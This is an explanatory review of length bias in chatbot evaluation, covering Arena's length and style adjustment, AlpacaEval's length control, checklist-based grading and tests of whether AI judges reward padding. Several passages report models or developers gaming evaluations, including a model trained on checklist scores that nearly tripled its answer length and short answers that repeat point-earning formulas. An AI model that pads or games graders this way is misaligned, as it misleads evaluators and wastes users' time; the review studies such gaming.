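P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + Σ γd))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, each d is a difference between their answers in some feature, such as length, and γ is the weight on that feature. LMSYS, which then ran the site, used this approach in *Does style matter?* (2024) and found that adjusting for length and formatting changed the ranking of models. In its own account of the results, Arena called length "the dominant style factor".

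*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is a much more detailed analysis of votes from Compar:IA, a similar site backed by the French government. It covers 137,293 votes in which one answer won outright, across 116 models. The researchers measured formatting, vocabulary, readability and sentence structure as well as length, and had complete measurements for 127,092 of the votes.

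With all the variables included in the analysis, an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, or about a 52% chance instead of 50% in an otherwise even contest. Bold text (11.0%) and varied vocabulary (16.8%) had somewhat larger associations.

The 8.3% probably understates how strongly length predicts winning, because another measure in the analysis partly duplicates it. That measure, the type-token ratio, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. A lower ratio was associated with winning, so the analysis attributes some of the association with length to the ratio instead. The figure for length was larger before the researchers added the language measures. They caution that length, formatting and the type-token ratio overlap too much for any of the separate estimates to have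 a simple meaning.

Adjusting for which model wrote each answer also made a large difference. Without that adjustment, the figure was 29.1% instead of 11.0% for bold text, and 32.3% instead of 16.8% for varied vocabulary. Much of the apparent preference for a style is therefore a preference for models that happen to write that way. The 8.3% for length already includes this adjustment. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading such figures as the effect of a single model writing more, because two answers can still differ in correctness and in many other ways the analysis doesn't measure.

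In a comparison of short and long conversations, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds after several. The figure for length fell less, from 10.9% to 7.7%, and that drop could be due to chance. This hints that length does more than make a good first impression, since otherwise we might expect its figure to fall as sharply as the one for bold text. However, users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may want different things from those who stop after one exchange.

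### Has the preference changed since 2024?

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model. People at a research conference and online then compared the chatbots' answers. Each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it before a second round of voting. The researchers discarded votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers.

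In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that produced a winner. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. These figures don't adjust for which models wrote the answers, and people generally gave higher ratings to the chatbots that wrote more. The next table gives the weights on style after that adjustment, alongside the values Arena published in 2024. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

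| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one that was a standard deviation longer would have a 54% chance of winning in RSI Arena's first round and a 60% chance in its second. The Arena figure corresponds to 56%, which lies inside both of RSI Arena's wide intervals, based on 795 and 1,096 votes, so there is no good evidence that the preference for length has grown or shrunk. Lists, however, were clearly more strongly associated with winning in both rounds than in the 2024 figures.

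These weights can't be compared directly with the 8.3% from Compar:IA. Arena and RSI Arena divide the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so a 200-word answer against a 100-word one counts as a much bigger difference than 1,100 words against 1,000. Compar:IA's analysis treats both as a difference of 100. If voters respond to proportional differences, as the rise from 57% to 81% suggests, the Compar:IA method will tend to make length look less important.

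One agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever" and encouraged its chatbot to write more. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash increased its median answer from 61 tokens to 508, and its deficit against NVIDIA's chatbot shrank from 207 rating points to 35, even after adjustment for length and formatting. (A gap of 100 points means the stronger model should win about 64% of votes.) The one trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its median from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with NVIDIA's. Huang and colleagues can't attribute either result to length alone, because the agents also changed other things. But a median of 61 tokens, about 45 words, probably left many questions half answered, so the added text may well have been useful.

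### Content and length bias in the same number

All these analyses account for differences between questions and raters, and for average differences between models. The comparison of two replies from one model does so most fully. But none of the analyses can show whether the longer answer won because it gave people more information.

To see why, suppose that ratings depend on both length and useful content. An extra unit of length adds δ points by itself, which is length bias, and an extra unit of useful content adds κ points. Suppose also that each extra unit of length brings λ extra units of content on average. An analysis that measures length but not content will then find a weight on length of

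δ + κλ

In PRISM this came to 5.56 points. The ratings would fit equally well if it were all length bias (δ = 5.56, κλ = 0), all content (δ = 0, κλ = 5.56) or any mixture of the two.

Adjusting for more measurements helps only if they capture the missing content. PRISM's measure of relevance uses a small language model to compare the meaning of the question with that of the answer, and its measure of density counts digits and capitals. No independent reader checked which answers were correct or complete. Extra measurements can also remove some of the effect of better content. A fuller answer may need a list to set out its extra points, so an analysis that holds lists constant removes part of the benefit of being fuller. The association between length and ratings that remains after such adjustments is therefore not an estimate of length bias, nor an upper or lower limit on it.

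PRISM's short answers make the result harder to apply to current chatbots. At 240 words a minute, a 57-word answer takes about 14 seconds to read, so participants could read all four in under a minute. They had little need to judge answers by length instead of reading them, though they might still have relied on length instead of checking facts. Short answers also leave less room for padding, so when one grows from 40 words to 70, the addition may well be a reason or an example, as in the step from "Yes" to the complete answer about freezing rice.

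The median length on Compar:IA was 691 tokens, very roughly 500 words, and the association with length there was much weaker among answers that were already long. PRISM therefore provides some evidence about whether people prefer 80 words to 40, but very little about whether they prefer 800 to 400. The 2025 follow-up doesn't provide that evidence either, since even its wordiest models opened with replies of only about 60 words.

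## Does adjusting scores for length remove a bias or a real merit?

Several of the best-known chatbot rankings use length adjustment, which estimates how models would rank if their answers were equally long. They subtract all the weight that an analysis of votes gives to length, even though that weight includes both length bias and the value of whatever content longer answers contain.

### How the adjustment works

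Arena's adjustment adds a term for length to the Bradley-Terry model, the formula given earlier for reward models. LMSYS first expresses the length gap in each vote as a share of the two answers' combined length:

d = (length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

The length gap between a 300-word answer and a 200-word one is the difference divided by the total, 100/500, or 0.2. LMSYS rescales these gaps to a common spread, then fits the models' strengths, a and b, together with a weight on length, γ. A's lead over B in a given vote is then a − b + γd, where d is the rescaled length gap.

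Because each model has its own strength parameter, the fit estimates γ from votes that compare the same models at different length gaps. If A beats B 70% of the time when A's answer is much longer but only 50% when the answers are equally long, γ is positive. The last step is to set d to zero and rank the models by strength alone.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are usually one standard deviation longer than B's. A 60% win rate is a lead of 0.41 on the formula's scale. Arena's 2024 weight on length accounts for 0.25 of that lead, and the remaining 0.16 gives A an adjusted win rate of 54%.

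Adjusting for length predates Arena's version. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compared training on AI feedback with training on human feedback, fitted a relationship between people's choices and the ratio of the answers' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length. The paper calls the method imperfect because the estimate depends on how well that relationship is fitted.

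Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, adapted the approach to AlpacaEval, whose fixed reference answers by then came from GPT-4 Turbo. Their formula has three terms:

P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + φ·tanh(g) + h))

Here s is the difference in strength, g is the length gap in standard deviations, and h accounts for some requests being harder than others. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer than the other gains little from extra length. Each model has its own weight φ. Dubois and colleagues get the adjusted win rate by setting the middle term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over all requests.

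### What changed in the rankings

LMSYS introduced its adjustment in August 2024, when users were asking why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. It published rankings adjusted for length, for formatting and for both, in which several models can share a rank.

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
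| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Adjusting for length alone dropped Grok-2 mini nine places. Adjusting for formatting affected GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus more than adjusting for length did. On hard requests, adjusting for both tied Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the top model.

By late October 2026, the adjusted ranking had become the default view, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page, which tracks Arena's scores. Arena still publishes both versions for text, images, search and documents.

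On AlpacaEval, adjusting for length helped the June 2023 version of GPT-4 most among the leading models. Its answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, and the adjustment raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. An open model from the company Snorkel, whose answers were about a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Dubois and colleagues found that open models with preference training lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's tendency to favor longer answers.

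Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a third ranking, based on votes from people using the company's chat application. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

### The case for adjusting

A ranking is not much use if developers can climb it by telling their models to write more. Dubois and colleagues tested this by asking models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. The table shows each model's usual win rate with each instruction and with neither, with the length-adjusted rate in brackets.

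| Model | Asked to be concise | No instruction | Asked for detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% (41.9%) | 50.0% (50.0%) | 64.3% (51.6%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% (23.0%) | 18.3% (23.7%) | 24.6% (23.2%) |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% (18.2%) | 15.7% (25.3%) | 24.4% (30.3%) |

GPT-4 Turbo starts at 50% because it is compared with its own normal answers. Adding one sentence that asked for detail raised its score to 64.3%, and adjusting for length removed nearly all of that gain. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report a similar result on the Arena-Hard-Auto test in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. After an adjustment for length and formatting, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7.

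The detailed answers may have been better, and neither experiment tested this. But there is a good argument for adjusting scores for length even if they were. Anyone who wants detail can ask for it, so a model shouldn't rank higher just because its developer told it in advance to give detail. Dubois and colleagues make a similar point when they say that users think of these tests as ranking models, not models together with their instructions. The argument is weaker for users who never think to ask, and for a model that has nothing useful to add when asked.

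Competition can also weaken the link between length and quality. AlpacaEval's designers at first didn't adjust scores for length, because the data they had examined showed that people had a similar preference for longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public ranking, developers could tune their models to the AI judge's preferences. Even if longer answers had been better on average before that, answers lengthened to win may not be better.

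Adjusting scores for length makes this kind of gaming harder but doesn't end it. In the table, asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raised its adjusted win rate by five points. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a small Llama model trained to write to a requested length. Its adjusted win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on that length.

The other main evidence for adjusting is that it improves agreement with people. Across 38 models, length adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean identical rankings. (The improvement is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, with a p-value of 0.07.) But Arena's ranking wasn't adjusted for length at the time, so it included any credit voters gave to length. The closer match therefore suggests that the AI judge gave length more credit than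 people did. That is a reason to correct the AI judge's scores, but it doesn't show that people's votes need the same correction.

Li, Chiang and colleagues compared rankings based on the AI judge's verdicts with rankings based on people's votes. When they adjusted both for style, the rank correlation was 98.6%. When they adjusted only the votes, it was 94.9%. When they adjusted neither, it was 96.7% on hard requests, so some of the high agreement comes from treating both sides alike. Two rankings can agree closely after the same adjustment even if it removes something valuable from both.

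### How adjustment can erase a better model's lead

In a hypothetical example, voters care only about how many useful points an answer covers. Each extra point multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.5. Two models each answer equal numbers of three kinds of question. Neither pads its answers, and every point takes 50 words.

| Question | Thorough model | Thin model | Length gap, d | Thorough model wins |
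| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 4 points, 200 words | 4 points, 200 words | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 6 points, 300 words | 4 points, 200 words | 0.2 | 69% |
| Broad | 6 points, 300 words | 2 points, 100 words | 0.5 | 84% |

The thorough model wins 68% of the votes overall. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula with a length term (leaving d unscaled for simplicity) gives a weight on length of about 3.3 and a difference in strength of only 0.05. Setting d to zero lowers the thorough model's win rate to 51%. The two models then look almost equal, although the thorough one covers 16 points for every 10 the other does.

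The votes would not reveal the mistake, because the fitted formula predicts win rates of 51%, 67% and 84% for the three kinds of question, very close to the real figures. If instead both models always covered the same points, the longer answers were padded, and voters simply liked length, the votes and word counts could be exactly the same, but the adjustment would be right.

LMSYS lists as a limitation that length and quality may rise together, and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Dubois and colleagues assume, but do not show, that length is an "undesirable" route by which a model's answers influence the judge. Hu and colleagues, who avoid the regression by using length-matched references, divide quality into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does. If judges are right to value the extra information, comparing answers at equal length excludes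 part of what makes an answer good. But Hu and colleagues' measure of information is statistical and doesn't show whether a reader needs that information.

Scale AI's results give a reason to doubt that these weights measure only style. Its formula also included loading time, and answers that took longer to appear won more often, even though few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but grants that the formula may have missed some other cause. For example, slower answers may have had more reasoning behind them and been better. If the weight on loading time can include quality, so can the weight on length. Adjusting for loading time moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh.

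Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) found in *VisionArena* that the weight on length also varies with the task, based on 30,000 comparisons of answers about images. The weight was 0.46 for requests to describe a picture and 0.36 for creative writing, but 0.19 for homework and 0.17 for identifying people, places or objects. They suspect that voters fall back on style when both answers are acceptable. Voters called both answers bad in only 11% of description requests, compared with 31% for homework. But someone who asks for a description may also want more of the picture described, and then extra length is part of doing the task well. Chou and colleagues say that producing long or neatly formatted answers is "not necessarily bad".

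They also tried to control for content by counting the named people, places and things in each answer. Answers with more names won more often (a weight of 0.13), but length still had a weight of 0.27 overall. Counting names is a crude measure of content, and wrong names count as much as right ones.

In RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues found that adjusting for length lowered the correlation between ratings and median answer length from 0.78 to 0.72. The remaining correlation may exist because the chatbots that gave longer answers were better, or because the adjustment was incomplete.

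### Estimating answers that a model never wrote

Another problem arises when a model always writes more than its opponent. With no equal-length answers to compare, its win rate at equal length has to be extrapolated. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this and suggests asking such models for shorter or longer answers. People or AI judges could then compare answers of similar length directly, though changing the instruction may change more than length.

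Dubois and colleagues sabotaged a set of GPT-4 answers to show how badly extrapolation can go wrong. They kept the answers that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length, and cut the rest, which were most of the set, to a few characters. The unadjusted win rate was 3.7%. But because nearly all the bad answers were now short, the formula attributed their losses to shortness, and the adjusted win rate was 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore limit how much the formula can attribute to length, which reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate.

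### Scoring the content separately

To justify a length adjustment, researchers need a measure of content that doesn't come from the votes. In the example above, they could add the number of points covered to the formula. The weight on length should then fall to about zero if voters cared only about coverage, but some should remain if they liked length for its own sake. The data would also need some padded answers and some dense ones, because otherwise the effects of length and coverage would be hard to separate.

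One way to measure content is to list what a good answer to each question should contain and have a judge mark which items are present. Such a list is usually called a rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges using rubrics generally gave longer answers to the same question higher scores, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. This is weaker evidence of a preference for length than it seems, because the answers came from two models whose average scores were almost identical (0.875 and 0.868), even though the first wrote about 230 characters per answer and the second about 520. Scores varied much more among the three sets of short answers, from 0.790 to 0.934.

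According to the paper, answers that cover more of the checklist are usually both longer and better, but a wordier style earns nothing extra. A length adjustment based on how scores vary with length among answers to the same question would have marked the wordier model down for a style that hadn't helped it. But the evidence comes from only two models, which may differ in other ways. If the wordier one knew less, a judge's bias toward length could have offset that.

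A checklist can still reward longer answers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested this by asking two models for concise, ordinary or detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900 and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 820 to 2,500, and both models' scores rose with length. The researchers used these results to estimate length-adjusted scores for ten models. They present the adjusted scores only as a check on the main ranking, which is sensible because the request for detail changed what the answers contained as well as their length, so the adjustment could not isolate the effect of length.

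In medicine, some of the extra points may come from warnings or tests that a doctor would want, and others from mentioning everything that could be on the checklist. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on checklist scores, its average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with whether answers met criteria that require something, such as an error, to be absent. The paper cautions that this is only a correlation.

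If a checklist contains only things to include, a 300-word answer and a 3,000-word answer that both include everything on it get the same score, even though the longer one takes ten times as long to read. Deducting points for errors and irrelevant material would make it riskier to mention everything. Weighting the items by importance may also help. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) derives weighted points from a reference answer, and this method's scores were less affected by length than those of the other methods tested.

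Training on checklists doesn't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the average answer fell from 683 tokens to 364 when a model was trained on reusable health criteria, and to 425 when it was trained on criteria written by people. *Health-SCORE* warns that short answers can also exploit a checklist, for example by repeating a formula that reliably earns points, and recommends checking them against criteria people wrote independently.

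## Do AI judges reward added words that carry no new content?

Length adjustment has to estimate what the extra words in an answer were worth. Content-matched comparisons avoid that problem because researchers choose the extra words themselves. Many of these tests use AI judges, which can compare hundreds of altered answers at little cost. AI judges tend to reject padding that is plainly repeated or off topic, but several reward smoother padding that explains at greater length what the answer has already said.

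### Repetition and digression

In 2024, Hu and colleagues padded GPT-4's answers to the AlpacaEval requests in two crude ways. They pasted each answer three times in a row, and separately they told GPT-4 to go off topic and fill its answers with trivia and anecdotes. GPT-4 then judged both kinds of padded answers against its own ordinary ones.

Both kinds won less than half of their comparisons, and the digressive answers did much worse than that. A judge that only counted words would have chosen the tripled answer every time. The results were similar when Meta's Llama 3 70B was the judge, but the much smaller Llama 3 8B gave the tripled answers a markedly higher win rate.

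These tests rule out only the crudest length bias. A judge can mark down an answer pasted three times because it looks like a malfunction, yet still prefer longer answers in general. The padded rice answer also repeats itself, but its last sentence restates the advice in new words, so it doesn't look like a malfunction.

Judges don't always catch irrelevance either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* describes a medical experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which long answers still got high scores when paired with unrelated questions. The digression in Hu and colleagues' test may have been easier to spot because the judge also saw an ordinary answer to the same request, a comparison that isn't available when a judge scores one answer at a time.

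### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for concise answers, limited to the most crucial points, and for detailed ones. The concise answers won 16% of comparisons against ordinary answers, and the detailed ones won 66%. Ten reward models also scored detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest. In nine of the ten, scores rose more from concise to ordinary answers than from ordinary to detailed ones.

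GPT-4 therefore rejected one kind of longer answer and welcomed another. Hu and colleagues explain this with the split mentioned earlier, which applies to quality as a judge sees it:

Quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer, and it reflects qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. On this account, a tripled answer loses because it is less desirable and contains no more information than the original. Asking for detail produces a winning answer because it adds information without reducing desirability.

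Hu and colleagues measure information mass as conditional entropy. In general, this means how unpredictable an answer remains to someone who has read the question. To calculate it they use von Neumann's formula:

Entropy = −Σ λ log λ

Each λ is the share of a text's variation that lies in one direction, as a language model represents the text, and the shares add up to 1. The entropy is 0 if all the variation lies in one direction, and log 4, or about 1.4, if it is spread evenly over four. Entropy therefore rises with the variety of a text, but pasting the same text three times doesn't change its entropy.

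The next table gives the entropy of each of the five sets of answers that GPT-4 wrote for AdapAlpaca, and each set's win rate against GPT-4's ordinary answers, which have an entropy of 0.569.

| Average words | Average entropy | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Entropy and the win rate rise together up to about 700 words. In the last step, entropy rises again but the win rate falls by four points. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent.

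This measure captures how varied an answer is, which is different from how much useful information it contains. The digressive answers had about the same entropy as the ordinary ones, and so did answers that GPT-4 had been told to make biased or illogical. A warning about rice left out overnight and an anecdote about somebody's rice cooker could add the same amount of entropy to an answer, although only the warning would help the person asking. A judge that rewards information mass could therefore be rewarding either completeness or varied padding.

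Desirability has problems too. Hu and colleagues define it as independent of length, yet they use it to explain why an answer loses when the only change is to paste it three times. They also don't measure it separately from the judge's verdicts, so they can attribute a longer answer's win to information mass and its loss to desirability. The split between the two reasonably describes what a judge might weigh, but these experiments could hardly have proved it wrong.

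One of their own examples shows why the distinction between variety and usefulness matters. The task was to decide whether a tweet calling a woman an idiot was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words about context, nuance and potential harm, while people preferred a much shorter one. The long answer no doubt had more information mass, but a yes-or-no question hardly needed it.

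### Elaboration without new facts

The expanded answers in Soumik's tests are closer to the padding that chatbots write. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote both the original answers, which averaged 64 words, and the expanded ones, which averaged 178. The subjects included maths, coding and creative writing. The second set of pairs compared full answers with cut ones.

Soumik sets out what each kind of judge should do:

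- A judge that responds only to length should prefer the expanded answer in the first set and the full answer in the second.
- A judge that responds to useful content should also prefer the full answer, but should call the expanded pairs ties or lean towards the shorter version.
- A judge that responds to neither should have no preference on the expanded pairs and choose the full answer only half the time.

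Choosing the full answer is therefore compatible with either of the first two descriptions, and only the expanded pairs can tell them apart.

The expansion score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Over 50 pairs, a judge that chose the longer answer 30 times, chose the shorter one 10 times and called 10 ties would score +0.40. A judge that always chose the longer answer would score +1. Soumik tried several prompts. Under the simple prompt, the judge had to give a verdict with reasons, and under the step-by-step prompt, it had to write an analysis first. The combined prompt added ratings for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and the judge saw each pair in both orders.

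| Judge | Expansion score, simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Combined prompt | Chose full over cut answer, simple prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

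With 50 pairs, the margin of error on an expansion score can be as large as 0.28 either way. With the simple prompt, Llama and Gemini Pro clearly preferred the longer answer, and Gemini Flash probably did. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no preference, so they don't establish that Claude preferred shorter answers. Even Llama, with a score of +0.44, chose the longer answer in only 36 of the 50 pairs, assuming it called no ties.

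Claude comes closest to judging answers by their useful content. It chose the full answer over the cut one every time with the simple prompt and 96% of the time with the step-by-step prompt. But its expansion score turned slightly positive with the more elaborate prompts, and GPT-4o's rose by 0.30. Soumik suggests that elaborate prompts may make the longer answer seem more thorough. With the combined prompt, the judge also rates completeness and depth, and an expanded answer can look better on both without adding any facts.

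The combined prompt nevertheless raised some judges' agreement with human raters. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, Claude's agreement rose from 58% to 69.5%, Gemini Flash's from 63.5% to 71% and Llama's from 65% to 69.5%. All three also had higher expansion scores with this prompt than with the simple one. Choosing a prompt for its agreement with human raters could therefore produce a judge that rewards padding more.

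In 16 of the 50 expanded pairs, Gemini Flash's "expansion" was shorter than the original answer. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the test the longer answer was the original. The claim that the expansions contain no new facts rests on how Soumik had the model write them. Elaboration can also help without adding facts, for instance by explaining a step that a beginner would miss, so a judge that rewards it isn't necessarily wrong.

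Formatting could also lead judges to prefer longer answers, because longer answers have more room for headings and lists. When Soumik presented the same content once as plain prose and once with headings, lists and bold text, four of the five judges preferred the formatted version by +0.40 to +0.76, a stronger preference than most of them had for length. But Claude scored +0.68 for formatting and −0.12 for expansion, so a judge can prefer formatting without preferring length.

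### Summaries of nearly equal length

Another way to test judges is to remove the difference in length and see whether the preference disappears. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* does this for the summaries behind the earlier 74% figure. Four models had summarised science articles from the *Guardian*, with a target of 10% of each article's length. The researchers then used a program to count the words in each summary. If the count was more than 10% off the target, the program sent the model the size of the error and a request for a rewrite, up to 100 times.

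After the rewriting, the longer summary won 57% of the pairs in which a judge reached a decision. The rate for each of the four judges was between 54.7% and 59.1%. The average gap in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one.

Much of the drop from 74% to 57% may have come from making short summaries more complete. Before the rewriting, the typical summary by GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open model that was in half of the comparisons, was 23% of its target length. For an 800-word article, that means about 18 words instead of 80. A judge that preferred the longer summary may well have been right. When a summary was too short, the program prompted the model to use the missing words for more important details. The rewriting therefore evened out content as well as length, so the 17-point drop doesn't measure the size of the judges' length bias.

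It may seem strange that a gap of one word could still be associated with winning. But the one-word figure appears to be an average of the winner's length minus the loser's, in which every win by a shorter summary counts as a negative number. These negative gaps cancel most of the positive ones. If pairs differ by D words whichever summary wins, and the longer one wins 57% of the time, the average is

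0.57 × D − 0.43 × D = 0.14 × D

An average of about one word then implies a typical difference of about seven. The same calculation for the original summaries gives about 28 words instead of 13 or 14. A seven-word difference is plausible under the researchers' rule, since summaries with a target of 80 words could have 72 to 88. Seven words is also enough to name the scientist or give the size of the effect.

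The 57% could therefore still reflect real differences in content. The researchers point out that summaries of the same length needn't contain the same information. Some models may also have both written closer to the upper limit and chosen better facts. Since the analysis doesn't adjust for which model wrote a summary, the effect of those better choices would look like an effect of length. A small length bias would explain the 57% just as well, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also had no human ratings to compare with the judges' ratings.

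When two summaries were nearly equal in length and the judges couldn't call a tie, swapping the order of the summaries changed the judges' choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article. The researchers think that judges fall back on position when they can't easily tell which summary is better. Judges might fall back on length in the same way, in which case length would matter most in close comparisons.

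### When people see a tie

*PRIMEAPE* contains many naturally occurring close comparisons. Its human annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call a tie on each criterion. The 68.7% figure given earlier is an average over these five criteria of how often AI judges chose the longer answer when the annotator called a tie and the judge did not.

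If the tied answers were equal, a judge without a length bias should choose the longer one about half the time. But one answer may be slightly better in a way the annotator missed or thought too small to matter. Across all pairs, annotators favoured the longer answer for overall quality 67.8% of the time, after an adjustment for ties. If the longer answer were better equally often among the tied pairs, an unbiased judge that could detect these small differences would choose it about 68% of the time. The observed figure was 69.5%. The ties alone are therefore weak evidence of length bias in judgments of overall quality.

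The safety results are harder to explain this way. Annotators saw no difference in safety in 94.6% of pairs, as expected when most requests are harmless. When a judge still rated one of the tied answers safer, it chose the longer one 68.5% of the time. An extra warning might occasionally make the longer answer safer, but a longer answer also has more room for harmful content. For truthfulness, the figure was 69.4%, although longer answers make more claims that could be false. A judge that treats length as a sign of quality would produce this pattern across all the criteria.

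Comparing judges with human annotators on the same pairs of answers is more informative. On average, the 12 judges favoured the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%. For overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer about as often as the annotators did (0.2 percentage points less) when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 points more often when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

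Judges may therefore favour longer answers most when the difference in length is large, which fits poorly with the idea that length is only a tie-breaker. *PRIMEAPE* cautions that an answer twice as long usually also says more. The judges might have valued the additional content more than people did. Some annotators may also have missed good points in the longer answers, since only one person labelled each pair, although someone else reviewed the label.

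Three of the judges also appear in Soumik's tests, and the two sets of results disagree. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred Soumik's longer answers, but its preference for length in *PRIMEAPE* exceeded the annotators' by only 2.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 had no clear preference in Soumik's simple test, but its preference in *PRIMEAPE* exceeded the annotators' by 6.6 points. Only Llama 3.3 70B had a marked preference for length in both (9.9 points in *PRIMEAPE*). A judge's length bias evidently depends on the test used to measure it. A judge may be good at recognising elaboration and still give more weight than people do to the extra points in a naturally longer answer.

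### Separating new content from extra words

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) also tried to separate the effect of length from that of content, using statistics. They took 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, written by 23 models and judged by 102 researchers, and had four AI judges compare the same pairs. They then estimated how much a judge's chance of choosing an answer changes with its length, citations and unique content, allowing for differences between models and between subjects.

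Hou and colleagues measured unique content by matching the words of each answer with the words closest in meaning in the other answer. An answer has more unique content when the other answer covers less of it. In the rice example, the complete answer has a lot of unique content compared with the bare "Yes", while the padded answer should have little compared with the complete one. Length in this analysis therefore comes closer to measuring extra words that repeat what the other answer says.

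The general-purpose models Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B were still much more likely to choose longer answers after this adjustment. Length had a negligible effect on the choices of Skywork-Critic 70B, a model trained specifically to compare answers. Length also had little effect on the human researchers, who were 1.2 points less likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation of extra length, a difference that could be due to chance.

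All four AI judges, however, rewarded unique content much more strongly than the researchers did. When the researchers judged, an increase of one standard deviation in unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points. This measure has the same weakness as information mass, because it counts paragraphs about things nobody asked for. Skywork may therefore have learned to ignore restatement while still rewarding additions the reader didn't need.

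Hou and colleagues' results are weaker evidence than a content-matched test because they did not use pairs of answers written to differ only in length. A longer answer with the same broad content as a shorter one may also be clearer or better argued, and their analysis would attribute that advantage to length.

### Telling judges to ignore length

The simplest remedy for a judge that is too generous to padding is to warn it about length bias, as the MT-Bench prompt does. Hou and colleagues tested this by adding a one-sentence warning to the prompt. Each of their four judges made the same choice as before in at least 97% of cases. The warning therefore changed the win rate of longer answers by at most three percentage points, which is a small change for judges with preferences as strong as Gemma's and Qwen's.

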